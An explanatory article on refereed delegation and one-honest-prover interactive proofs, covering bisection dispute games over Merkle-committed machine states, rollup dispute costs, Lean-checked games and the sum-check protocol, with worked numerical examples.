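# Interactive proofs with one honest participant: how a weak verifier checks the work of untrusted systems

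## Checking a computation too large to repeat

In an interactive proof, a party with great computing power exchanges messages with a party that has little, to convince it that a claim is true. In an interactive proof with one honest participant, the weak party puts its question to several powerful parties and assumes only that at least one of them answers truthfully, without knowing which. When the answers conflict, a fixed procedure narrows the conflict down to something the weak party can check alone, and the check exposes a liar. Computer scientists have studied such protocols since 1988, at first as abstract games and later as a way to buy computing power from strangers. AI debate, in which a person judges between two AI systems that argue against each other, uses the same idea.

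A client that needs a program's output but has no machine that could produce it in reasonable time can rent one. *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, Walfish and Blumberg's survey of the field around 2013, gives several reasons to doubt the result. Cloud providers run systems so large and complicated that some executions will probably go wrong. They have no strong incentive to ensure that every result is correct, and the client cannot inspect their systems. A misconfigured machine, a corrupted file, a faulty chip or deliberate fraud can produce a wrong answer that looks right. The client cannot check the answer by rerunning the program because it lacks the computing power to do so.

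The weak party is the *verifier*, and each powerful party is a *prover*. Some authors call the verifier a client, referee or judge, and the prover a server or oracle. The verifier is weak only relative to the provers. It may be a phone or a laptop, and in *Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* it is a program that runs on a blockchain.

### States, steps and circuits

A *state* is everything a machine needs to continue, namely the contents of its memory and registers and its place in the program. The *step function* takes one state and returns the next. Applying it T times to an agreed starting state s₀ gives the *trace* s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and the last state contains the output. For example, a toy machine's state could be a number below 100, and its step function could square that number and keep the last two digits. Starting from 3, the machine passes through 9, 81, 61 and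 21 and reaches 41 after five steps.

Suppose that the prover claims 29 instead, and that the verifier asks for the whole trace. The prover could send 3, 9, 81, 61, 27, 29. Four of the five steps are correct, including the last one, since 27² = 729. The step from 61 to 27 is false, because 61² = 3721. The prover could have put the error at a different step, but if the step function is deterministic, any trace from the agreed start to 29 must contain an error, because correct steps lead only to 41. A verifier that knew which step was false could refute the claim with one multiplication. The difficulty is finding that step when the trace has a trillion of them.

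Some protocols work on a *circuit* instead of a trace. A circuit is a network of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier ones. As Walfish and Blumberg explain, a program with a bounded running time translates into a circuit whose size is not much larger than the number of steps the program takes. They call an assignment of values to all the wires a *transcript*. A transcript is valid if the input wires carry the agreed input, every gate has worked correctly, and the output wires carry the claimed output. No valid transcript exists for a false output, just as no correct trace leads to 29. A valid transcript therefore proves the result, but it doesn't help a weak verifier, because reading it takes as much work as running the program.

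### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

In practice, a state may fill gigabytes, so the trace is too large for the verifier to receive. Provers send hashes instead. A *hash function* H turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits long. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but the assumption is that finding one would take more computing than anybody has. A prover that sends H(d) makes a *commitment* to the data d without sending d itself. It cannot later pass off other data as d, because the hash would not match.

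A plain hash has one inconvenience: to check a single item, the verifier needs all the data that went into it. A *Merkle tree* removes this. Suppose that the data are four items a, b, c and d. The prover hashes each item and then hashes the results in pairs:

- h_ab = H(H(a), H(b))
- h_cd = H(H(c), H(d))
- root = H(h_ab, h_cd)

The verifier keeps only the root. When it asks for the third item, the prover sends c together with two hashes, H(d) and h_ab. The verifier hashes c, combines H(c) with H(d) to get h_cd, combines h_ab with h_cd, and compares the result with the root. If a prover could pass this test with a different third item, then two different inputs would have the same hash at some level, and the prover would have found a collision.

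Each doubling of the number of items adds one hash to a proof of membership, so with 2³⁰ items, about a billion, the proof contains thirty hashes, just under a kilobyte. When the items are the cells of a machine's memory, the root commits the prover to the machine's whole state. A single step of the machine reads and changes only a few cells, so a verifier that has the roots from before and after the step can check it with a few of these proofs.

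### The one-honest guarantee

With a single prover, two properties define a proof system. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, always or nearly always. *Soundness* is a bound on the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol can make this bound small. If the verifier accepts a false claim in one run with probability at most one half, it accepts the claim in all of forty independent runs with probability below one in a trillion.

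Soundness is *statistical* if the bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power, and *computational* if it holds only against provers with limited computing power. A protocol that relies on hashes to bind the provers has only computational soundness, because a prover with unlimited power could find a collision and then open one commitment in two ways.

*Refereed delegation* gives the same computation to two or more provers and adds rules for settling disputes between them. Write f(x) for the correct output on input x, n for the number of provers, and ε for a small probability of error. The protocol lays down what the verifier does and what an honest prover does. It has the *one-honest guarantee* if the following holds for every input x, for every place the honest prover may occupy among the n, and for every joint strategy of the other n − 1:

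the verifier outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − ε.

The other n − 1 provers may share what they know and coordinate their lies, so the definition treats them as a single adversary. This adversary knows which prover is honest, but the verifier does not. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), which introduced the model, lets the cheaters break ciphers, forge signatures and try out every possible outcome of their actions. The computational version of the guarantee covers only joint strategies that are computationally feasible.

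The verifier has to finish with the correct output. This is a stronger requirement than in a single-prover proof, where a verifier that catches a lie rejects it and still has no answer. When one prover is honest, the correct answer is among those the provers give, and the verifier has to identify it. For yes-or-no questions, Feige and colleagues point out that their protocols always establish either the assertion or its negation.

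The definition so far doesn't limit how much work the prover or the verifier does, but delegation requires limits on both. If the computation takes T steps, an honest prover should need little more than T steps of work, because someone has to pay to run it on a real machine. The verifier should need far less. Ideally, it reads the input and output and then does work that grows with the logarithm of T, which is about 40 for a trillion steps. A protocol that meets both limits is *doubly efficient*.

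A verifier can get the correct result as long as one prover is honest, however many others lie, though more liars take more time to eliminate. Feige and colleagues describe the procedure for a verifier that can address each prover separately. The verifier asks every prover for the result. If two disagree, it runs the dispute protocol between them and discards the loser. The honest prover never loses a dispute, so it is never discarded. Each dispute removes one prover, so with n provers, all the remaining answers agree with the honest one after at most n − 1 disputes.

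### Other ways to trust a stranger's answer

The common remedy is to replicate the task on several machines and take the most frequent answer. Feige and colleagues consider it uninteresting when fewer than half of the provers cheat, since a majority vote already solves that case. When liars are the majority, they can win the vote by agreeing on a false answer, as three provers out of five would. Recruiting more provers helps only if most of the newcomers are honest, and one adversary can pose as many participants (a *Sybil attack*). Walfish and Blumberg add that replication works only if failures are independent, but cloud platforms tend to run the same hardware and software throughout.

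A client can spot-check a computation by recomputing a small sample of the results. This works if errors are frequent, but a client that rechecks 100 results from a very large batch in which one in ten thousand is wrong has about a one percent chance of finding an error.

A client could instead compare the provers' answers and rerun the task itself whenever they differ. This satisfies the one-honest guarantee with no error, but a single liar can force the client to do the full computation by sending one wrong answer. A client that cannot run the computation therefore gains nothing from this method.

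Rerunning works well, though, when the disputed piece is small. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) applies the idea of competing provers to comparing machine-learning models. In its simpler protocols, two provers look up values at many sample points for the verifier. If they disagree, the verifier looks up one disputed value itself and from then on uses the answers of the prover that was right. One lookup is enough, however many points are sampled, because a prover that has lied once cannot be the honest one. Refereed delegation tries to shrink a dispute about a long computation until settling it takes as little work as that lookup.

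Single-prover proofs need no honest party. In the designs that Walfish and Blumberg survey, the prover encodes the transcript of the computation as a longer, redundant string, and the verifier checks a few randomly chosen places in it. The encoding lets the verifier detect an invalid transcript from those few checks, provided that the prover could not predict them. Both sides must do extra work. The earliest constructions would have needed thousands of years to generate and check a proof. By 2013 researchers had sped them up, often by a factor of a trillion, but the most efficient provers still did 10 to 100 times as much work as simply running the computation, and they handled only restricted kinds of computation. Systems for more general programs required so much setup work from the verifier that it had to reuse the setup on many inputs to save work overall. *Improved Delegation of Computation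 using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Chung, Kalai and Vadhan, 2010) starts from a scheme that also separates setup from the work on each input. After the offline setup, each input requires only two messages, and the verifier's work is polynomial in the logarithm of T. All these figures are more than a decade old and do not describe current systems.

Assuming that one prover is honest can greatly reduce the verifier's work. In *Refereed Learning*, the verifier wants to choose the more accurate of two models, but finding the true value at any point may require an expensive experiment. With two competing provers, the strongest protocol needs only one such query, and the chosen model's error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, for any small ε fixed in advance. Canetti and colleagues say that to do comparably well with a single prover, the verifier would have to learn the true value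 at almost every point in the domain. This result covers one kind of task, and a second prover may not help as much in others.

Multi-prover proofs, which also date from 1988, use several provers too, but in a different way. The verifier questions the provers separately and cross-checks their answers, as detectives do with suspects. This can expose a lie even when all the provers planned it together, provided they cannot communicate during the questioning. In *Verifiable computation using multiple provers*, Blumberg, Thaler and colleagues (2014) used this model for delegated work because the single-prover protocols of the time either covered few kinds of computation or needed a very large amount of setup work.

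Isolation between provers is hard to enforce, or even observe, for a client that rents machines over the internet. Refereed delegation lets dishonest provers communicate freely but requires one prover to be honest. Some refereed protocols also require that the verifier's messages to one prover stay hidden from the others. Whether it is safer to assume isolation or one honest prover depends on the case. A client that picks providers with rival interests has some reason to expect an honest answer from one of them, while a client that keeps two devices in separate sealed rooms can rely on isolation without assuming that either device is honest.

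### Where the guarantee stops

If every prover gives the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. In the protocol of Feige and colleagues, the verifier first asks both provers for the result and stops if they agree, so it accepts the wrong answer without checking a single step. Provers can agree on a wrong answer without conspiring, because machines that share a faulty compiler or a flawed processor will make the same mistake on the same input. Homogeneity, which Walfish and Blumberg raise as an objection to voting, is therefore a problem here too, but a smaller one, because one machine that differs from the rest is enough to start a dispute.

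If all the provers lie but their lies differ, a wrong answer still wins the dispute. Suppose the toy machine's correct result is 41, but one prover claims 29, with the trace 3, 9, 81, 61, 27, 29, and another claims 25, with the trace 3, 9, 81, 65, 25, 25. The traces agree up to 81 and differ at the next state, so the verifier squares 81, gets 6561, and rules for 61. It eliminates the prover that claimed 25 and accepts 29, although losing a dispute shows only that the loser is wrong, not that the winner is right. The verifier never checks the winner's own false step, from 61 to 27, because it came later in the trace and neither prover had any reason to point it out.

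Besides telling the truth, an honest prover has to run the whole computation, object to false claims, and answer every question until the dispute is over. The protocol of Feige and colleagues treats a prover that fails to reply as a cheater, because otherwise a liar could avoid losing by not answering. A truthful prover therefore also loses if its connection fails when a reply is due. The guarantee assumes that a reliable honest prover takes part, but it does not address what would motivate one to do so.

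The formal definition in *Refereed Learning*, by Canetti and colleagues, assumes that one prover follows the protocol. The paper remarks that the guarantees often seem to hold even when neither prover is inherently honest and the two simply have opposing goals. Its evidence is that people use refereed delegation in real applications where provers have an incentive to tell the truth. This is an observation, not a theorem. It is plausible for a contest that only one prover can win, since each then gains by exposing the other, but it offers no assurance if both would gain from the same lie.

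The guarantee also applies only to a specified program and input. The verifier has to know which program should be run and on which input, or at least hold a fingerprint of the input. If the program does not compute what the client needed, even an honest prover will return the wrong result.

### From two lawyers to rented servers

Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz presented "The Noisy Oracle Problem" at a cryptography conference in 1988. The title refers to one of the paper's two versions of the model, in which a single trustworthy prover communicates over a line where an adversary can block or alter many of the messages. The other version has several provers, at least one of them truthful. The paper motivates this version with a court case in which two lawyers know every detail and the judge has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to understand the facts, because then his client wins, and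 the other wants to mislead the judge. The judge doesn't know which lawyer is which and has to use what they know to find the facts.

Their protocol settles who wins a two-player game from a given position, when both sides play perfectly and the game ends after a reasonable number of moves:

1. The verifier sends the position to both provers and asks whether White or Black can force a win. If they agree, it stops.
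2. It asks the prover that backs White for a winning move. If no move comes, Black wins.
3. It makes the move on its own board, sends the new position to the prover that backs Black, and asks for a reply. If no reply comes, White wins.
4. It repeats the exchange until the game ends.

The verifier needs to know only the rules of the game, not strategy. The honest prover has backed the side that can force a win and plays the winning moves, so it cannot lose. Games of this kind can encode every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the input, however long it takes. A weak verifier with one honest prover can therefore settle any question in PSPACE.

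The argument becomes harder when the provers are anonymous and the verifier cannot tell who sent which answer. Some cheaters can then back the correct side and deliberately play it badly to discredit it. If the verifier discards moves, it may discard the honest one, but if it keeps them all, it soon has too many games to follow. Feige and colleagues solve this with a table of positions that never exceeds n rows and n columns. In each round, a prover may pick one column and make a move in every position it contains, and the chosen columns become the rows of the next table. An honest prover can always keep one row or column in which every position is won for the correct side, which is enough for the verifier to reach the correct result.

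They also proved that, on such a network, if the adversary sees the honest prover's message before sending its own, the verifier cannot settle any question outside PSPACE, even with secret coin tosses and only one cheater. If the honest prover is instead known to speak last, it can choose its message so that all the messages combined give the right answer, and the verifier can then settle any question.

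In 1988 this looked like a large advantage over proofs with a single prover, which researchers believed to be much weaker. Within a few years, however, Lund and others, together with Shamir, showed that a verifier that tosses coins and questions one all-powerful prover can also settle exactly the problems in PSPACE (Feigenbaum 1998, *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*). A second prover was therefore no longer needed to reach that class.

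In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied games in which each of two players remembers its own exchange with the referee but cannot see the other's. According to Feigenbaum, they proved that one round is enough for all of PSPACE, whereas the chess-like protocol continues for as long as the game lasts. With many rounds, the referee can decide every problem in EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The referee decides correctly with probability at least two thirds, and the result holds for players with unlimited computing power.

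These protocols are impractical because they rely on a prover with unlimited computing power. In the 1988 protocol, the honest prover plays a perfect game, and for the hardest games of this type the known methods take exponential time. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered only computations that a server can actually carry out, and asked for protocols in which an honest server does a realistic amount of work and the client very little. Their protocol handles any efficiently computable function and assumes only a collision-resistant hash function. The client finds the disputed step by binary search, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length of the computation. They described the protocol for Turing machines, a simple theoretical model of a computer, and adapted it to the x86 processors in ordinary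 PCs. They built a prototype for Windows programs, named Quin, ran it on commercial cloud servers and judged it practical.

The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), contains a second protocol that is statistically sound and needs only one round and no hashing. At the time, every known one-round protocol with a single server was only computationally sound. The second protocol builds on the algebraic technique of Feige and Kilian and on a single-prover protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. It covers fewer computations than the first because it requires shallow circuits, which many processors could evaluate quickly in parallel, with wiring regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate.

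## Finding the first false step by bisection

In the hash-based protocol of Canetti and colleagues, the verifier keeps halving the disputed stretch of a computation until only one step is left, then checks that step itself. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) restates the protocol for a machine with registers and addressable memory.

### The protocol

The verifier and both provers first agree on a machine, a starting state and a maximum number T of steps. A machine that halts early simply stays in its last state. Each prover therefore has a state to report for every step number up to T, even if the two disagree about when the program ended. The verifier holds only a *state root*, the root of a Merkle tree built over all the words of the starting state. With two provers, A and B, the protocol runs as follows:

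1. Each prover runs the machine and sends the state root after T steps. If the two roots are equal, the verifier accepts the result and stops.
2. Otherwise, the verifier sets u = 0, where the provers agree, and v = T, where they disagree.
3. It asks both provers for the state root at the midpoint between u and v. If the answers are equal, the midpoint becomes the new u. If they differ, it becomes the new v.
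4. It repeats the comparison until v = u + 1. The provers now agree on the root after u steps but disagree on the root one step later.
5. It asks A for a log of the memory accesses in that one step and uses the log to compute the next root. If the result is the root that A claimed, A wins. If the result differs, or if A sends no valid log in time, B wins.

The verifier then adopts the final root that the winner sent at the start. It reads the output by requesting the words that contain it, along with Merkle proofs against that root.

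Only A has to defend its claim about the last step. The machine can reach only one next state, so at most one of the two roots is right. If A's root is wrong and one of the provers is honest, the honest one must be B.

### An eight-step dispute

Suppose a machine's state is a single number below 101. In each step, the machine squares the number, adds 1, divides by 101 and keeps the remainder. Starting from 2, it passes through 5, 26, 71, 93, 65, 85 and 55 and reaches 97 after eight steps. The honest prover claims 97. The liar gives the same numbers for the first five steps but writes 84 instead of 85 at step 6. It computes the remaining steps correctly from 84, getting 88 at step 7 and 69 at step 8, so it claims 69.

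These states are small enough for the provers to send them without hashing. The verifier makes three comparisons:

| Agreed at | Disputed at | Midpoint | Honest prover | Liar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 93 | 93 | agreement moves to 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 85 | 84 | dispute moves to 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 65 | 65 | agreement moves to 5 |

The only step still in dispute is the one from 65. The verifier calculates 65² + 1 = 4226, which is 41 × 101 + 85. The next state is 85, so the liar loses. The verifier has done one of the eight calculations.

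A cleverer liar could try to defend 69 with a trace that contains no arithmetical errors: 71, 93, 65, 85, 55, 97, 17, 88, 69. This trace has the right length, but it starts from 71 instead of 2. If the liar answers from it, the provers disagree at step 4 (93 against 55), step 2 (26 against 65) and step 1 (5 against 93). The verifier then checks the step from the agreed start by calculating 2² + 1 = 5, and the liar, who claimed 93, loses again.

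The liar can invent each answer after seeing the previous ones instead of sticking to one trace, but every answer either matches the honest prover's or moves the dispute to an earlier step. In both cases, the provers still agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end.

Bisection doesn't always find the earliest false state. Suppose the liar's trace also contained a false number at step 2 but returned to the correct 93 at step 4. The verifier would never ask about step 2 and still end up at step 6. Any step from an agreed state to a disputed one is enough to expose the liar. To find the earliest difference, the verifier needs commitments to the provers' whole traces. These commitments become important in disputes among many parties.

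### Checking one step without seeing the memory

In a real dispute, the provers agree on a state root, and the verifier has none of the data behind it. It needs only the few words that the disputed instruction touches: the instruction itself, some registers and perhaps a cell of memory. The prover lists these accesses in order. In Nehab and Teixeira's format, each entry in the log gives:

- the type of access (read or write)
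- the address
- the word stored there before the access
- the neighbouring hashes that connect this word to the state root

The verifier runs one step using its own implementation of the machine's instructions. At each point, this implementation determines which address the machine must access next and whether it reads or writes there. The verifier checks that the log entry matches, then hashes from the word up to the root. If the result matches the current state root, the word is genuine and the verifier can use it.

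For a write, the verifier checks the old word in the same way, then replaces it with the new word, which it has computed itself. It recomputes the hashes from that word up to the root, using the same neighbouring hashes, to get the new state root. The neighbouring hashes are still valid because changing one word alters only the hashes on the path from that word to the root.

For example, suppose a state of four words, a, b, c and d, has root H(h_ab, h_cd), and an instruction replaces c with a + c. The log contains a with the hashes H(b) and h_cd, and c with the hashes H(d) and h_ab. After checking both words against the root, the verifier computes c′ = a + c and the new root H(h_ab, H(H(c′), H(d))). This verifies the change to the whole state without requiring the values of b or d.

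Checking the old word just before overwriting it also establishes that the neighbouring hashes are genuine. Without this check, a prover could send the hash of some other word d* in place of H(d). The new root would then commit to a state in which d had changed as well, although the instruction never touched it.

### Why the honest prover wins

Suppose one prover is honest. Throughout the search, the root the provers agree on at step u is correct, and the liar's root at step v is false.

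Both statements hold at the beginning, because the verifier has the correct starting root and the liar's final root differs from the honest prover's, which is correct. If the provers give the same root at the midpoint, it is correct, since the honest prover gave it, and the midpoint becomes the new u. If they give different roots, the liar's is false, and the midpoint becomes the new v. Both statements therefore remain true after every comparison, whatever the liar answers. Each comparison halves the distance between u and v, so a single step is left after about log₂ T comparisons.

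The verifier now has a correct root for the state before that step. If A is the honest prover, it sends the genuine log, the verifier's calculation produces A's root, and A wins. If A is the liar, its root is false, and a genuine log produces a different one. To win, A would need a log with a false word or a false neighbouring hash that still leads to the correct root. Such a log would contain a collision in the hash function, which A cannot feasibly find, so A loses and B, the honest prover, wins.

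The proof relies on the hash function being collision-resistant only when a prover reveals data that a root commits to, which happens in the last step and when the verifier reads the output. During the search, the verifier only compares roots, and a root that differs from the correct one is false whether or not collisions exist.

The verifier uses no randomness, and a dishonest participant gains nothing by reading every message. As Nehab and Teixeira note, earlier refereed protocols needed private channels between the referee and the participants, and collision-resistant hashing removed that need. The protocol therefore suits a blockchain, where anyone can read both the verifier's program and its messages.

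The machine also has to be deterministic. If a program reads the clock, draws random numbers or depends on which of two threads finishes first, two honest provers can arrive at different states, and one of them will lose the dispute. Small differences in floating-point arithmetic between processors can have the same effect. Nehab and Teixeira use the Cartesi Machine, a software emulator of a processor. It starts from completely specified conditions and has no access to outside randomness, so two computers that run it from the same state always produce the same trace.

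The provers and the verifier must agree on the starting state, as the trace from 71 to 69 showed. An honest prover also needs the data behind the starting root, because it cannot run a program from a hash. *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can fail in a *rollup*, a system that executes transactions outside a blockchain and posts the results on it. Some rollups post only the hash of each batch of transactions and rely on a committee to supply the batch on request. An adversary that controls enough of the committee can post a hash, withhold the batch and claim a resulting state in which it has stolen all the tokens. Other participants cannot compute the correct state, so they cannot dispute the false one. The paper adds a game in which anyone can demand the data, and the blockchain discards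 the batch if its backers do not publish it.

Finally, the honest prover must reply in time. According to Capretto and colleagues, rollups use something like a chess clock. Each player has a fixed amount of time for the whole game, which runs down only during that player's turns. They report a general consensus on one week per player. If each move had its own deadline instead, a liar could use up every deadline in a 40-move dispute.

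### What a dispute costs

Write T for the number of steps, s for the number of words in the state and k for the length of a hash. In each round of the search, the verifier receives and compares two hashes, which costs about k. There are log T rounds (logarithms here are to base 2), so the search costs about k log T. For the last step, the log has a constant number of entries, each with one neighbouring hash for every level of the Merkle tree. The tree has log s levels, so checking the step costs about k log s. Up to constant factors, the verifier's total cost is

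k log T + k log s.

For example, suppose a computation takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, on a machine with 2³⁰ words of memory, and each hash is 32 bytes long. The search needs 40 rounds, in which the verifier receives 80 hashes, or 2,560 bytes. If the disputed instruction reads three words and writes one, the four log entries contain 30 neighbouring hashes each, another 3,840 bytes in all. The verifier evaluates the hash function 31 times for each read and 62 times for the write, or 155 times in all. Settling the dispute therefore takes little more than 6 kilobytes of data. Doubling the length of the computation would add one round and two hashes.

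A prover that restarted from the beginning for every midpoint might have to repeat most of the computation 40 times. Nehab and Teixeira avoid this by having each prover keep a copy of the state at the last point of agreement. From there, it runs only half of the remaining stretch to reach the next midpoint. These runs take fewer than T steps in total (T/2 + T/4 + T/8 + …). An honest prover therefore executes fewer than 2T steps, including the original run, however the liar behaves.

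It also has to hash its state in every round. Building a Merkle tree over s words costs about ks, so the provers' total cost is about

T + ks log T.

The second term can be large. For 2³⁰ words, building the tree takes about two billion hash evaluations, and building it 40 times takes about 86 billion. Since each evaluation takes many processor instructions, the hashing could take more work than the computation itself. If the program changes only a small part of its memory, the prover can avoid much of this work by keeping the tree and recomputing only the paths above the changed words.

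If the provers agree, the verifier doesn't need bisection. Each prover runs the program once and hashes only the final state, and the verifier compares the two hashes. Dispute protocols are therefore attractive when lies are rare, because they add very little work until someone makes a false claim.

### From Turing machines to Linux

The one-step check is simple for a Turing machine. In each step, the machine reads one cell of its tape, then follows a small table of rules to overwrite that cell and move to a neighbouring one. An ordinary processor has a far larger set of instructions, and the verifier must be able to simulate any that a disputed program might execute.

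Canetti and colleagues showed that this was possible for x86 processors by building a prototype, Quin. They tested it with several parameter settings in *Refereed delegation of computation* and found it efficient for both the servers and the client. Readers can download the code of the 2011 version from Riva's list of publications, *Research*.

The Cartesi Machine is a later emulator designed specifically for the protocol of Canetti and colleagues. It emulates RISC-V, an openly published instruction set also used in physical chips, and can boot Linux. It maintains a Merkle tree over its entire state and can write the access log for any step. It also takes snapshots of its state and can restore them quickly, which a prover needs to do when it goes back to the last point of agreement.

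Nehab and Teixeira tested it with a program that calculates electricity bills. The program starts Linux, unpacks a day of meter readings from 100 households, checks the signature on each file, loads the data into a database and works out what each household owes. This takes 10,248,000,888 instructions, which the emulator ran in 109 seconds on a single processor core without hashing any intermediate states. Two provers that disagreed about a bill would need 34 rounds of bisection to find the disputed instruction. An honest prover would spend less than another 109 seconds re-executing parts of the program, plus the time to hash 34 intermediate states.

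To test their referee, Nehab and Teixeira built dishonest machines that interfere with the state at a chosen instruction. One of them changes a household's readings just after the program has checked their signature. The program then runs correctly on false data, so a client that looked only at the program's own checks would notice nothing. Bisection finds the point where the word in memory changed although no instruction had written to it. Other machines also falsify the access log to make the change look like the effect of a real instruction. Nehab and Teixeira call these attempts futile, as the proof predicts.

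### Fewer rounds

For a verifier on a blockchain, the number of rounds is often a bigger problem than the amount of data, because every message has to wait for the blockchain to process it. The provers can use fewer rounds by dividing the disputed stretch into more than two pieces. Capretto and colleagues call this a *k-dissection*, and it is also known as *k-way splitting*. Let q be the number of pieces, since k already stands for the length of a hash.

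In each round, both provers send the state roots at the q − 1 points between the pieces. They agree at the beginning of the stretch and disagree at the end, so there must be a piece where they agree at its beginning and disagree at its end. The verifier continues with that piece. The proof works as before, and the number of rounds falls from log T to log T / log q, but each message becomes longer. For 2⁴⁰ steps and 32-byte hashes, the figures are:

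| Pieces per round | Rounds | Hashes from each prover | Data from each prover |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 1.3 kB |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 1.9 kB |
| 16 | 10 | 150 | 4.8 kB |
| 32 | 8 | 248 | 7.9 kB |
| 1,024 | 4 | 4,092 | 131 kB |

Going from 2 pieces to 16 removes three quarters of the rounds and adds only a few kilobytes. Going from 32 to 1,024 saves only four more rounds and requires more than 16 times as much data. The provers still re-execute fewer than T steps in total, but they have to hash their state at every dividing point, which means over 4,000 times with 1,024 pieces. Capretto and colleagues also mention that each move has to fit under a blockchain's cap on the work it will do for one transaction.

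*Role-switching* saves messages in a different way. In a simple turn-based game, one prover always defends. It posts the state at the midpoint and its opponent names the half it disputes, so each halving takes two messages. With role-switching, the opponent names the disputed half and posts its own midpoint and end states for that half in the same message. The verifier accepts the message only if this end state differs from the defender's. The first prover can then attack the opponent's version the same way, so each message after the first halves the disputed stretch.

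In the eight-step dispute, the liar opens by posting 2, 93 and 69 for steps 0, 4 and 8. The honest prover accepts 93 but not 69, so it disputes the second half by posting 93, 85 and 97 for steps 4, 6 and 8. The liar rejects 85 and posts 93, 65 and 84 for steps 4, 5 and 6. The honest prover accepts 65 and rejects 84, so the verifier does the same calculation as before. The game takes four messages instead of the six needed with fixed roles.

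The honest prover can always make its move in this game. Each stretch the liar posts begins at a state that the honest prover has accepted or posted itself, so that state is correct. The stretch ends at a false state, because the verifier requires the liar's end state to differ from the honest prover's. Somewhere in between, the liar's version must go from a correct state to a false one, and the honest prover attacks there. Role-switching also works with more than two pieces. With 32 pieces, the players need nine messages to narrow a trillion steps down to one, compared with 80 in the simple game with fixed roles.

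### Proofs checked in Lean

The proof that the honest prover wins is short, but a working system also needs a program for the verifier and a strategy for the honest player, and either can contain mistakes. Capretto and colleagues point out that a faulty dispute game might let someone overturn a correct result, or might leave no way to challenge a false one. They ruled out such errors in the design of some games using Lean 4, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a formal proof.

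Their games concern the batches of transaction requests that a rollup processes. A batch is *legal* if it meets four conditions:

- enough members of the committee have signed it
- every request in it is valid
- no request occurs in it twice
- no request in it occurs in an earlier legal batch

Each condition has a game between a player that defends the batch and a player that claims the batch violates the condition. The Lean library, about 5,000 lines long, models the claims, the moves open to each player and the strategies for honest players. It contains proofs that an honest player can always win these games. The strategies are executable, so a participant can run the same strategy that the proof covers.

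The games are easier to verify than a dispute about an arbitrary program because each concerns a fixed algorithm whose parts are known in advance. One building block settles whether a particular request is at a particular position in a batch, given the root of the batch's Merkle tree. For a batch of 4,096 requests, the Merkle proof is a path of 12 hashes. A general dispute protocol would compile the check into a program of around 2²¹ instructions and bisect its trace, which would take 21 moves per player. Capretto and colleagues bisect the path in the tree instead, which takes four moves per player, or one if the blockchain can check the whole path in one transaction.

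The Lean proofs do not cover every game in the paper. When a committee member publishes a compressed batch, another player may claim that the data does not decompress to the right batch. The two then bisect the decompression program's trace, which has fewer than 2²⁷ instructions for 4,000 requests. For this game, Capretto and colleagues rely instead on the general result about refereed delegation. They also assume that the blockchain eventually processes every message correctly and that the honest player can pay the fees for its moves.

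The formal proofs also don't cover the dispute games that existing rollups use, in which two players bisect the execution of arbitrary programs. Verifying those games would require reasoning about an interpreter that can execute any program, and about how to extract its exact state after each instruction. In 2025, Capretto and colleagues knew of no such formalisation and expected one to be much more complex than theirs.

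## Algebraic checks with one prover and with two

In bisection, the verifier uses the honest prover's answers to find a false step. A verifier with only one prover cannot do this, but it can instead translate the computation into polynomials and ask about them at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree differ at almost every point, so if the prover alters even one value, a random point will very probably expose the change.

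### Sum-check

The basic tool is *sum-check*, which lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs while evaluating the polynomial only once. Take the polynomial

g(x, y) = xy + 2x + y

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The verifier wants the sum of g over the four inputs in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The values are g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 2 and g(1,1) = 4, so the true sum is 7. An honest prover convinces the verifier as follows:

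1. The prover claims 7. It leaves x open, adds up over y, and sends the result, g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X + 1.
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 and 6, which add up to 7 as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and sends it as a challenge. Since 5 × 10 + 1 = 51, the prover must now show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 51.
3. The prover sends g(10,Y) = 11Y + 20.
4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 20 and 31, which add up to 51. It picks a second random number, say 7, and calculates 11 × 7 + 20 = 97.
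5. The verifier calculates g(10,7) = 70 + 20 + 7 = 97 itself. The numbers match, so it accepts the sum.

The verifier saves nothing with four inputs, but with 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms and the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g. The messages stay short because the verifier knows the highest power of each variable in g and rejects any message with a higher power.

### How a false sum fails

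Suppose a liar claims that the sum is 8. It cannot send 5X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so it has to send a different line, such as 6X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 7. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at X = 0. If the verifier picks 0, the liar only has to show that g(0,0) + g(0,1) = 1, which is true, so it can answer honestly from then on and the verifier will accept 8. After any of the other 100 challenges, the liar has a new false claim to defend. If the challenge is 10, for example, it must show that g(10,0) + g(10,1) is 61, although the true value is 51.

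The liar again needs a false line. It could send 21Y + 20, whose values at 0 and 1 are 20 and 41. This line meets the true one, 11Y + 20, only at Y = 0. The verifier picks Y = 7 and gets 21 × 7 + 20 = 167, which is 66 modulo 101. Since g(10,7) is 97, the verifier rejects the claim.

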